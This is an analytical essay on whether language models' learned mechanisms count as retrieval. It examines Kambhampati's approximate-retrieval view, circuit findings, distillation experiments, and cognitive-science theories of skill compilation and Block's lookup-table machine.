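# Whether mechanisms learned from training examples still count as retrieval

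## The approximate retrieval view and its answer to learned algorithms

The approximate retrieval view holds that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce their answers by recalling their training data inexactly and recombining it. Its best-known defender is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who came to the subject from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal.

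If researchers found an algorithm in a trained model, a procedure that works out answers instead of recalling them, that would seem to show that the model does more than recall. A defender of the approximate retrieval view can reply that the model got the algorithm from its training data, so running it is another form of retrieval. Judging that reply takes some knowledge of what training does to a model and what it means to find an algorithm in one.

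### Models, weights and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Formally, it computes P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth token given all the tokens before it. To write, the program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A neural network does the computing. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition, with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Nobody chooses them by hand. They start out random, and the training program adjusts them by gradient descent: it feeds the network a passage, measures how low a probability the network gave to the token that really came next, works out for each weight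 which small change would shrink that error, and moves the weight slightly that way. If L is the error and η a small step size, the rule for each weight w is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

After training on trillions of tokens, the network predicts text very well. It no longer has access to the training passages and works only from its weights and whatever text a user gives it.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the weights come from data, but they disagree about what training turns the data into. The training rule doesn't settle this, because the error L depends only on the network's predictions, not on how it reached them. A network that has stored "12 × 12 = 144" as a string and one that multiplies can predict that line equally well.

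Developers of recent models add a further stage, post-training, aimed largely at mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three central ideas: generate several candidate solutions, evaluate them with an external signal, and make the successful ones more probable. The signal can come from an exact answer checker, a compiler or a proof checker. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) examine DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 receives a synthetic problem, writes a long run of intermediate tokens (the chain of thought) and ends with an answer. A formal checker verifies only the answer, and training adjusts the weights to make sequences with correct answers more likely, whether or not the intermediate text made sense. This complicates the idea that the model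 recalls its training data, since much of the data at this stage is text that the model itself wrote, sorted by a checker.

### What Kambhampati claims

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) contrasts language models with databases. A database indexes its records and returns them exactly, whereas a language model has no records to return and must "probabilistically reconstruct completions for the prompt word by word". He calls this approximate retrieval. As a result, a model can't guarantee to reproduce an answer in full, even if the answer was in its training text. It will also mix and match, and Kambhampati traces both the apparent creativity of language models and their hallucinations (fluent falsehoods) to this. So a model writing something new doesn't count against the view, which predicts novelty of this mix-and-match kind.

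He denies that models do principled reasoning, which he points out often takes computationally hard search. Planning is his test case. A planner needs to know which actions are possible in a domain and what each one requires and changes, and it must then assemble that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. He accepts that models have much of this knowledge, but thinks many papers reporting an ability to plan mistook the knowledge for the ability to assemble it into a plan. He also concedes that the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Asking job candidates why manhole covers are round may once have revealed something about how they think, but a good answer today mostly shows that they have practised on old interview questions.

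His early evidence was that GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard block-stacking puzzle, and that its score collapsed when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions. These results come from 2023 models, so they explain the view's origin better than they support it now.

Kambhampati also calls language models "n-gram models on steroids", which is a weaker claim than it seems. A classical n-gram model is a table of counts that records how often each possible next word followed each run of n − 1 words. He describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3001-gram model, since it predicts each token from about 3,000 earlier ones. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ such runs, a number with more than 14,000 digits. No table of counts could cover them, and practically none of them occurs in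 any training text. When the network is given a new run of 3,000 tokens, it therefore can't look up how that run continued before. The n-gram label describes what the model predicts but not how it does so. "Reconstruct" partly explains how, though it describes the output more than the machinery.

### The view in 2026

Kambhampati still holds this view and now calls it a working hypothesis. In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine, for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that the newer reasoning models, which undergo heavy post-training, also perform approximate retrieval. He placed them between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. "There is no extra magic," he said. On his account, the intermediate tokens a model generates make a useful continuation more likely, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory.

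*Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) provides some independent support for Kambhampati's memory-jogging comparison. Gekhman and Herzig found that writing out reasoning helps models recall simple facts, even when the question needs no step-by-step solution. They identify two mechanisms. The first is priming, in which the model generates related facts that make the right answer easier to recall, as Kambhampati's comparison would lead one to expect. The second is latent computation, in which the model uses the extra tokens for processing that the written words don't spell out. This second mechanism is harder to classify because the recall depends on computation.

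Kambhampati does not deny what the models achieve, but he disputes the explanations of how they do it. When Quanta Magazine asked him about a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI that had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, he replied that "we are in wondrous times". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave the magazine an explanation opposite to Kambhampati's: "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would." Bubeck's evidence was the published chain of thought, but that is a rewritten summary, so it can't show much about the mechanism. The proof itself is harder for Kambhampati to explain, because a model can't recall a whole proof that nobody had written. He has to say that the model combined remembered pieces, and whether that counts as retrieval depends largely on what mechanism combined them.

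### Algorithms inside networks

Arguments from performance tend not to settle the question at this point, so findings from inside networks matter a great deal. A circuit is a set of a network's internal components that together carry out an identifiable step or algorithm. To find one, researchers record the numbers that the network computes on many inputs and form a guess about what some group of components does. They then test the guess by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see which behaviour depends on it. If the guess is right, only that component's supposed function should be impaired. For example, removing a component that carries the one in addition should make the network get 27 + 15 wrong but still get 22 + 15 right.

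In a well-known case, small networks learned to add on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers who analyzed some of these networks found that they represent numbers as angles and add by combining rotations. The training data contained only sums and their answers, with no angles. The same weights also give correct answers for pairs of numbers left out of training.

People understandably take this as a refutation, because the network does not answer by reconstructing a partly remembered "9 + 5 = 2", and some of the pairs it answers were never in its training data. One can doubt how much a toy network shows about a model with billions of weights. Still, if gradient descent can turn a list of examples into a procedure even once, we can't conclude that a model answers by recalling examples just because it learned from them.

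A defender of the view can respond that such findings are probably rare. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm," referring to reasoning models. He thinks they more likely draw on an ever larger set of examples and on well-designed reward signals.

Kambhampati's group has evidence on this from Searchformer, a model trained on step-by-step records of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The model writes similar records before it answers. When Kambhampati and colleagues checked these records against the rules of A*, a significant fraction were invalid. The model closed nodes it had already closed, or removed nodes from a list that did not contain them, and sometimes still reached the right answer. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so unfamiliar problems don't explain the errors.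 In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) also report that post-training by reinforcement learning made solutions more accurate without making the written steps more valid, and they warn against reading such steps as a sign of "algorithmic behaviors".

This is good evidence that the text a model writes is not a faithful run of A*, but much weaker evidence about what the weights compute. A network might compute one thing internally and write down another, and a model that gets the right answer after an invalid derivation presumably found it some other way. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim to what a user can read off the intermediate tokens, and exempt research into how the tokens help the model itself. So "probably" and "most of the time" are the right hedges, and the bet could prove right or wrong as researchers look inside more networks.

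### The compilation reply

The other response is the compilation reply. A defender can grant that the model contains the algorithm but argue that training compiled it from the data, so a model that runs it is still retrieving something, though something more general than a sentence. If this is correct, the clock-face network is also retrieving, and what it retrieves is a way of adding.

Kambhampati has made similar claims about narrower cases. The first was fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on problems of one type and their solutions. He reported in 2024 that his group's limited fine-tuning experiments had not significantly improved planning. He allowed that more data and effort might do better, but argued that fine-tuning only converts planning into "memory-based approximate retrieval". He likened the change to the way people turn slow, deliberate work into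 a fast habit, which he calls "memorization/compilation".

The second case is post-training. In a 2025 paper, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam described it as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval", though they left open whether such models have gone beyond retrieval. The idea is that before post-training, a model produces guesses and an external checker rejects the bad ones. Afterwards the model produces fewer bad guesses, so some of the work of checking has moved into the guessing. By 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues use milder wording, "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters", attributing the improvement to the verifier without calling the result retrieval. A 2026 interview with Kambhampati, *Reasoning Models and Planning*, has a segment on whether post-training amounts to reasoning or to "case-based retrieval", so the question was evidently still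 open.

The general form of the reply goes further than any of this. It covers the whole of training, including the first stage on ordinary text, where no checker is involved and there may be no prior reasoning to compile. It also covers mechanisms that researchers have taken apart and identified as algorithms, whereas Kambhampati was talking about models that guess better. Both extensions are generalisations that critics attribute to the view, and an explicit defence of them is hard to find. (François Chollet's picture of a model as a store of programs, which it fetches and runs, is a neighbour of the reply but concedes more.)

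It would therefore be unfair to attribute the general reply to Kambhampati, but he argues in a similar way in his 2024 passage on fine-tuning, so the reply shouldn't be dismissed as a view nobody holds. In that passage, he considers the possibility that more training would produce better plans, and he classifies that success in advance as retrieval because of how the model would have achieved it. Replacing "better guesses" with "an algorithm" in his argument gives the compilation reply.

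The reply is also in tension with his 2026 claim that models mostly don't learn the algorithm, which a circuit could contradict. He can consistently hold that claim and also say that a learned algorithm is retrieval anyway. But then the retrieval view doesn't depend on whether models learn algorithms, and finding circuits isn't evidence for or against it.

So a defender who gives this reply has to explain what makes a mechanism retrieval, if a procedure that produces answers the model never stored can qualify. The defender also has to say whether any finding about a network's internal parts or its behaviour could show that a mechanism is not retrieval.

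## Does coming from training data make a mechanism retrieval?

Spelled out, the compilation reply needs three premises:

1. The training data fix the trained weights.
2. Whatever the data fix is stored data.
3. Using stored data to answer is retrieval.

If all three are true, everything a trained network does is retrieval, whatever researchers find inside it. Anyone who thinks the clock-face network really adds has to reject at least one of them.

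### Data, weights and a straight line

The training data alone don't fix the weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights, and before it starts somebody has chosen an architecture (the layout of the network's layers and connections) and an optimiser (the exact rule for turning errors into weight changes). The trained weights w depend on all of these:

w = F(D, A, w₀, O)

Here D is the data, A is the architecture, w₀ is the starting weights, and O is the optimiser and its settings. A developer who trains twice on the same data from different starting weights gets two different sets of weights.

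This objection is correct, but by itself it does little to weaken the position. A defender can fall back on the claim that the data supply what the model knows. Random starting weights contain no French verbs, so a model that can conjugate *venir* learned to do so from its data.

The other ingredients still matter because they help determine what mechanism the data turn into. Suppose three programs receive the same thousand points, each a pair of numbers (x, y). The first stores them in a lookup table, with a separate entry for every x. The second uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, which takes a new x and blends the y-values of the stored points closest to it. The third fits a straight line. These programs work differently despite receiving the same data, so we can't tell how a program works from its data alone.

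The line also makes trouble for the claim that whatever the data fix is stored data. To fit it, the program looks for the slope a and intercept b that minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − axᵢ − b)². The solution is

a = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²  and  b = ȳ − ax̄

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The program can now delete all thousand points. It keeps two numbers, and it answers a new x with ax + b. Nobody could get the points back from those two numbers. Even someone who still had the thousand x-values would have only two equations for a thousand unknown y-values, and infinitely many different datasets would fit them. Ask the program about one of its own training points and it will usually get the answer slightly wrong.

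Unlike a straight line, a language model has billions of weights, which leaves room for a lot of text. Models do recite famous passages word for word, so they have stored some of their training data. But whether a network has stored a particular example has to be investigated case by case, and the compilation reply works only if the answer is always yes. Kambhampati is also awkward to cite in support of the reply, because he contrasts models with databases, saying that models have "almost as much trouble strictly memorizing as we do". A mathematical version of the claim, which rewrites a trained network's output as a weighted sum over its training examples, needs separate treatment.

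The slope and intercept count as stored data if the term covers any information derived from the examples. But under that definition, using stored data isn't always retrieval. If it were, a shop scale that a technician adjusted with known weights would be retrieving those weights every time it weighed an apple. The argument seems sound only if "stored data" changes meaning partway through, from anything derived from the examples, which includes a model's weights, to the examples themselves.

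### The pupil who learned long division

A pupil learns long division from twenty worked examples and then divides 7,391 by 23. She sees that 23 goes into 73 three times, writes down 3, subtracts 69, brings down the 9 and continues until she gets 321, remainder 8. Does her calculation count as retrieval because she learned the method from examples?

A mechanism learned from training data is partly retrieval. A student who has learned long division from twenty examples remembers that 3 × 3 = 9 and that bringing down a digit comes after subtracting. But she can't be remembering that the answer to a new problem is 321, remainder 8, because none of the examples contained it.

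*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, by the psychologist John Anderson (1981), shows how remembered and computed parts fit together in a model of column addition with twelve if-then rules. For a right-hand column of 4, 8 and 3, the rules keep a running total of 4, then 12, then 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. A few of the rules use a remembered sum, such as 4 + 8 = 12. The others only move attention between rows and columns or handle the carry. The rules don't list the sums of long numbers, and they would work just as well on a sum forty columns wide.

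A procedure can therefore involve retrieval without the whole answer being retrieved. One could still say that the pupil retrieves the method and then applies it. This claim, program retrieval, is weaker than the compilation reply because it treats applying the method as something more than retrieving it.

### Origin and operation

The compilation reply relies on a mechanism's origin (what produced it) to settle its operation (the steps from a question to an answer). But either one can be computation while the other is retrieval. For example, someone could work out every product up to 99 × 99 by hand and print the results in a booklet. The booklet was produced by computation, but a person who uses it is looking things up.

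The opposite case would be an engineer who sets a network's weights by hand to make it add on a clock face, and happens to match every weight in a trained network. The two networks would perform the same multiplications on every input, and ablating the same component would spoil the same answers in both. If the compilation reply is right, the trained network is retrieving and the handmade one isn't, although no measurement of the two networks could tell them apart.

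A determined defender might accept this and argue that retrieval, like some other concepts, may depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't a banknote. A man who dreams up a scene that happens to match his fifth birthday party doesn't remember the party, because the party didn't cause the scene.

I think the comparison with memory is fair, but it doesn't establish what the defender needs. Remembering requires more than a causal link to the past. A scar is caused by a fall, but it isn't a memory of the fall. To remember the party, the man must get back something he took in at the time. By analogy, retrieval needs both the right origin and an operation that brings stored content back, and the compilation reply provides only the origin.

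### Does origin predict failure?

The defender would do better to argue that a mechanism's origin matters because it predicts where the mechanism will fail, whether or not we call it retrieval. If a model learned its skill from examples, it should do well on inputs similar to those examples and badly on inputs unlike them.

Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) offer evidence for this in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, which tested reasoning models on 600 Blocks World problems. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of them and R1 solved 97%. When the names in the same problems were disguised, the scores fell to 52.8% and 42.6%. The disguise doesn't affect conventional planning programs, because it leaves the structure of the problems unchanged. The models also struggled with larger block-stacking problems, and when a problem had no solution, they confidently produced impossible plans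 and then justified them.

This is a much better argument than the compilation reply, because the results could have gone the other way. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact scores are dated, but the approach isn't. The same results also give the other side some support. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved none of the disguised problems, but o1-preview solved 317, and familiar names can't explain those successes.

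More generally, procedures also fail in ways that depend on how people learned them. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes an experiment in which some participants practised working out what LISP code would produce, and others practised writing LISP code to produce a given result. Each group was much better at the task it had practised. A later study found some transfer to the other task, but the asymmetry remained. Rules can explain this as well as remembered examples can, because reading code and writing it use different rules.

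Children's subtraction errors are a clearer case. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will say that 52 − 27 = 35, and will make the same kind of mistake on problems she has never seen. Anderson mentions Brown and VanLehn's suggestion that many such bugs come from children's attempts to patch a procedure they have only half learned. The child's schooling explains the error, but she produces it by following a faulty procedure.

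So a link between training and failure doesn't show that a mechanism is retrieval, though the detailed pattern of failure might. Someone who recalls answers should struggle with problems whose answers they haven't memorized, while someone with a faulty procedure should go wrong wherever the faulty step comes up. But anyone who uses these patterns to defend calling the mechanism retrieval is arguing from how it works, and no longer needs the point about where it came from.

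### Three meanings of "compile"

The word "compile" makes the reply more persuasive than it should be, because it suggests turning reasoning into memory, which is only one of the word's meanings.

A compiler translates a program into instructions that the machine can run faster. A compiled sorting program can sort a list that didn't exist when it was compiled, and nobody would call this retrieving the source code.

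In psychology, Anderson used "knowledge compilation" for the change from following instructions deliberately to carrying out a skill automatically. He modelled it in ACT, a computer simulation of thinking built from if-then rules, and split it into two processes. The process he called composition merges rules that regularly follow each other. Given the rules "if A then B" and "if C then D", it builds

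if A and (C − B), then B and D

where C − B means the conditions in C that carrying out B has not already met. The other process, proceduralization, writes facts directly into the rules, so that the person no longer has to call those facts to mind.

Anderson's informal example is dialling a telephone number. A beginner has one rule for dialling the first digit and another for dialling whichever digit comes next. Composition merges them into one rule that dials two digits in sequence. Proceduralization then produces a rule specific to Mary's number, 432-2815: if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3. With more practice, a single rule dials all seven digits.

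Part of Anderson's evidence came from a student learning the side-angle-side postulate in geometry, which says that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. The first time, the student read the postulate out, paused repeatedly and matched it to the diagram one piece at a time. After four more problems, he came to another that needed the postulate and recognised this "right off the top of my head", without reciting it. Anderson concluded that the student had stopped calling the postulate up from memory. One student's remarks can't prove Anderson's theory, but they illustrate how different it is from the compilation reply, because in his theory compilation removes an act of retrieval.

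The telephone example fits the retrieval view better. A rule that dials 432-2815 when the goal is to call Mary looks very much like an entry in a lookup table, because it gives one fixed output for one input. Anderson derives the geometry rule by the same processes, but that rule still has variables that stand for the triangles in a problem, so it applies to triangles the student has never seen. So even within Anderson's theory, we have to check whether the finished rule still accepts new inputs before we can say what kind of mechanism it is.

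The remaining sense comes from *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), in which the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed that people become automatic at a task by remembering their past answers. A child begins by counting to find 4 + 3, and after enough practice remembers 7. The child stops using the counting procedure rather than compressing it or speeding it up. Logan doesn't call this compilation, but the compilation reply works only if the word means this, and Logan's process is the only one of these that always ends in retrieval.

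Kambhampati's 2024 phrase "memorization/compilation" joins Logan's process and Anderson's as though they were the same. The 2025 paper connects post-training with a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, that intelligence is shifting the "test" part of generate-and-test into the "generate" part. A model could do this by remembering which answers passed the test, or by acquiring a procedure that avoids generating bad answers. The term "compiling" could describe either.

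### What retrieval looks like in people

Logan's theory is useful here because it has measurable consequences. He assumed that each encounter with a problem leaves a separate memory trace. When the problem comes up again, all of its traces race each other, and they also race the original procedure. Whichever finishes first supplies the answer. With N traces, the retrieval time is the fastest of N random times, which gets shorter as N grows but by less and less. Logan showed that this gives, at least approximately,

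RT = a + bN⁻ᶜ

where RT is the average response time, N the number of practice trials, a the fastest time the person can reach, b the time that practice can save, and c the rate of learning. The spread of response times should shrink with the same exponent c, which no rival theory had predicted.

He tested this with alphabet arithmetic. Subjects saw equations such as A + 2 = C and judged whether the second letter was that many places after the first. Beginners count through the alphabet, typically taking 400 to 500 milliseconds per count, so a problem with + 5 takes much longer than one with + 2. Each subject practised on 80 problems, which combined ten letters with the numbers 2 to 5 in true and false versions. Subjects saw each problem 72 times over twelve sessions.

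By the twelfth session the extra time per count had fallen almost to zero. Adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, as one would expect if subjects had stopped counting. In a thirteenth session the experimenters switched to letters from the other half of the alphabet. Responses slowed sharply, and the extra time per count went back up to about 400 milliseconds, so subjects had not become faster at counting in general. Logan points out that they also had not learned to count in twos and then in fours, as one might expect if they had been merging steps in Anderson's way.

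They could still answer, though, because they went back to the counting procedure. Someone with only remembered answers could not have solved problems with the new letters.

Learning on the + 5 problems suddenly sped up after about 24 presentations, which doesn't fit the smooth curve that Logan's formula produces. Several subjects said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. Logan did the same when he tried the task, remembering A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. The speed-up still supports the broader idea that people were switching to memory.

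Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, found a similar switch with an invented operation. To work out 4 # 17, subjects subtracted 4 from 17, added 1, and added the result to 17 to get 31. By about the sixtieth exposure to each problem, they had moved entirely to remembering the answers, and what they had learned was again highly specific to the problems they had practised. Rickard and Logan agreed that practice ends in retrieval but disagreed about how it gets there. Rickard argued that people choose between calculating and remembering at the start of each problem, because attention allows them to complete only one at a time. On his account, the smooth speed-up holds within each strategy but not across the whole course of practice.

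Some psychologists doubt that adults retrieve the answers even to simple sums. When adults add small numbers, each extra unit adds only about 20 milliseconds to their response time, against about 400 for six-year-olds, and researchers long took this as a sign that adults remember the answers. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, discuss evidence that adults may instead be counting very fast, and ask why researchers mistake this for retrieval. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot, in *Automatization through Practice*, also question a supposed sign of retrieval in alphabet arithmetic. Speed alone is therefore weak evidence of retrieval, because a well-practised procedure can also be fast.

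The switch to new letters is stronger evidence but not decisive. Counting on from the letters K to T mostly uses steps that a subject trained on A to J has not practised, such as going from R to S. Someone who had only become very quick at the practised steps would slow down on the new letters too. A better test would use new combinations of practised letters and numbers, for example by training on C + 2 and C + 4 and then testing C + 3. A fast counter should handle C + 3 easily, while someone relying on memory should have to slow down and count.

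Logan saw that his approach depends on knowing what a person has practised. He admitted that there were no accepted criteria for deciding whether a performance rests on memory, and suggested comparing trained problems with untrained ones where the person's history is known. A person's history is rarely known, but developers who have kept a language model's training data can in principle search it to find out which problems the model was trained on.

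### Training a model to skip the steps

Researchers at Meta have tried something close to Kambhampati's "compilation from System 2 to System 1" on a language model. In psychology, System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses System 1 to mean answering directly and System 2 to mean writing intermediate text first. It also uses the word "compile" for turning System 2 into System 1.

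They took Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, and had it answer questions using a method that produces intermediate text. They kept only the answers that passed a consistency check, such as matching the majority of eight attempts. They then discarded the intermediate text and fine-tuned the same model to answer the questions directly. No human supplied correct answers.

They tested four methods. In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question before answering it. In System 2 Attention, it rewrites the question to remove irrelevant or biased material. In Branch-Solve-Merge, which is used to judge other models' responses, it lists criteria, scores the responses on each one and combines the scores. Chain of thought is ordinary step-by-step working, which they tested on school mathematics problems.

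| Method and task | Direct answers before | With intermediate text | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention, questions with a biased hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
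| Chain of thought, school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The first four rows are successes, and the savings were large. Branch-Solve-Merge needed over 2,000 tokens per judgement, and the retrained model needed four.

The last-letter task is the most informative about retrieval. The model had to turn "Edgar Bob" into "rb", and training raised its accuracy from 30% to 98%. Yu and colleagues built 600 problems from 1,200 different words, with 200 problems each for training, validation and testing. If every problem had two words, as the example does, no word needed to appear twice. The model could hardly have been recalling past answers, because the test answers weren't among them. It also did far better than the method that produced its training answers, partly because of the consistency check, without which accuracy was 87.5%. What the model learned applied to new words, which resembles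 Anderson's compilation, or perhaps just a clearer grasp of what the task was, much more than Logan's remembered answers.

In mathematics, by contrast, the model solved 7.1% of new problems after training on 7,461 questions with answers, no better than it did before training, when given eight examples. Only about 57% of the training answers were correct, which probably hurt the result. But errors may not fully explain it, because the coin-flip training worked even though its answers also came from a method that was often wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems require a very different kind of reasoning.

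A plausible explanation is that each step in a mathematics problem needs the result of the previous step, and the model has to keep that result somewhere. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, describes written steps as an external memory in which the model records intermediate results and reads them back later. Removing the text removes that memory. But this can't fully explain the failure, because the survey also covers experiments in which researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless placeholders and could still recover the missing steps from the network's deeper layers. The network can therefore hold at least some intermediate results internally, so the failure in mathematics may be due to this model and how it was trained.

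Other researchers have had more success by removing the steps gradually. Yu and colleagues cite work by Deng, Choi and Shieber that greatly improved direct answers in this way, though these answers still fell short of full written reasoning. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) defines internalization as changing a network's weights so that it carries out the same procedure in far fewer steps, which is very close to Anderson's idea. In the experiments, a model learned to write out its steps and then to use fewer and fewer of them. But with each step it dropped, it became less accurate on inputs drawn in a different way from the training inputs.

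This is probably the best evidence that training can turn reasoning into retrieval. Logan's theory predicts a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs if remembered answers are taking over. But a network that had replaced a general procedure with a shorter, cruder one would lose accuracy too, and the overall score can't separate these explanations. Logan could tell when his subjects' memories ran out because they went back to counting, which took 400 milliseconds a step. A network trained to answer at once may have no slower method to go back to, and it takes much the same time whether its answer is right or wrong.

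## Lookup tables and reusable procedures

When response times can't distinguish a lookup table from a reusable procedure, researchers can ask how much the mechanism would have to store and which answers change together when they alter one of its parts.

A lookup table stores a separate entry for each input and returns the matching output. A reusable computation applies a fixed set of steps to many inputs, using the same internal parts, and produces answers the system never stored. These steps usually depend on small memorised facts, such as 7 + 5 = 12 in column addition. The smallest of these facts are the procedure's unit rules.

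### How much each has to store

A lookup table for adding two n-digit numbers needs an entry for each pair of numbers. There are 10ⁿ such numbers if we allow leading zeros, so the table needs 10²ⁿ entries. That means 10,000 entries for two-digit numbers and 10²⁰ for ten-digit numbers.

Column addition works from right to left. In each column i it takes the two digits aᵢ and bᵢ and a carry cᵢ, which is 0 or 1 (and always 0 in the first column). It then produces a digit of the answer, sᵢ, and a carry for the next column:

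sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

To add 478 and 356 by columns, we start on the right with 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. The middle column gives 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The last column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, each with or without a carry, so the method needs 200 rules for adding digits, plus a few instructions for moving along the columns. The same 200 rules work for numbers of any length. A lookup table for adding two forty-digit numbers would need 10⁸⁰ entries, about one for every atom in the observable universe.

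For single digits, the table is smaller than the procedure, with 100 entries against 200. A table is a sensible way to handle a small task, and it can reproduce any function with finitely many inputs. A perfect score on a finite exam therefore can't prove by itself that a system computed its answers. But we can rule out a table for that exam if it would not fit inside the system.

### A table that holds a conversation

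In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined the best-known lookup table in philosophy, a machine that nobody could build but that could chat sensibly for an hour by typed messages. English has finitely many words, so people can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining how a particular person, such as Block's aunt, would reply. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B and C.

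The machine would pass any conversation test of an hour or less, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes this and emphasises the machine's linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. Whoever is right about intelligence, everyone can agree that this machine retrieves.

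Block estimated how large the list would be. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and guessed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also described a more economical machine, in which the programmers store only one reply to each remark, in a branching tree. By the same figures, the judge's fifty remarks would still produce 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, because he was using it as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence. He admitted that tricks for saving memory only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

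Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives more weight to the resources a lookup table needs. He uses a similar table against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from a theorem of logic that no computer could match human mathematicians. Suppose that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before each decides that the other is conscious. A table of all such exchanges is finite, so a computer could in principle follow it, and no result about what computers can compute at all will show that a computer must fail to seem conscious. An argument that it must fail has to be about resources, and the resources the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

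Aaronson points out that nobody has shown that every program able to converse must be as large as a lookup table. Some critics of John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument also features a program that converses without understanding, argue that a compact program could converse well only if it contained representations of concepts and an ability to reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but declines to say whether compactness could make the difference between having a mind and lacking one.

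A language model is too small to be Block's machine, much as it is too small to be a table of n-gram counts. A trillion weights at 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to store the machine's 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

Block's discussion also bears on the compilation reply. He rejected the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. If his machine produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. But if engineers give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, much as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. So Block asks whether someone put in the particular answer, which is a much narrower question than where the machine came from.

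### A hundred entries or twenty

When a task is small enough for a lookup table to fit, size does little to show whether a system uses a table or a reusable procedure. In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined such a case, a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 sentences. The names include ones for John and Harry, and the predicates include ones meaning bald and happy.

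In a language with 10 names and 10 predicates, one speaker could understand all 100 sentences by holding a separate entry for each. Another could hold 20 entries, one for each word, and a rule for combining a name with a predicate. Both speakers give every sentence the same meaning, so an examiner who only asks what sentences mean can't tell them apart.

Evans suggested looking at how speakers gain and lose the ability. The philosopher Martin Davies later added a further test, which concerns how speakers revise what they know. The two speakers should differ in roughly these ways:

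| Event | Speaker with 100 separate entries | Speaker with 20 reusable entries |
|---|---|---|
| Meets an eleventh name in one sentence | Understands that sentence | Understands ten new sentences |
| Loses one entry | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences |
| Learns that a name belongs to someone else | Corrects one sentence | Corrects ten sentences |

Davies added his revision test because patterns of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts his example of a speaker who stores the 100 sentence meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, kept alive by two kinds of nutrient. If the supply fails along one line of the grid, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John at once, as if a single entry for "John" had gone. But the speaker has no such entry. The ten cells only share a supply line, which has nothing to do with their contents. Revision should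 expose this, because correcting one cell would leave the other nine unchanged.

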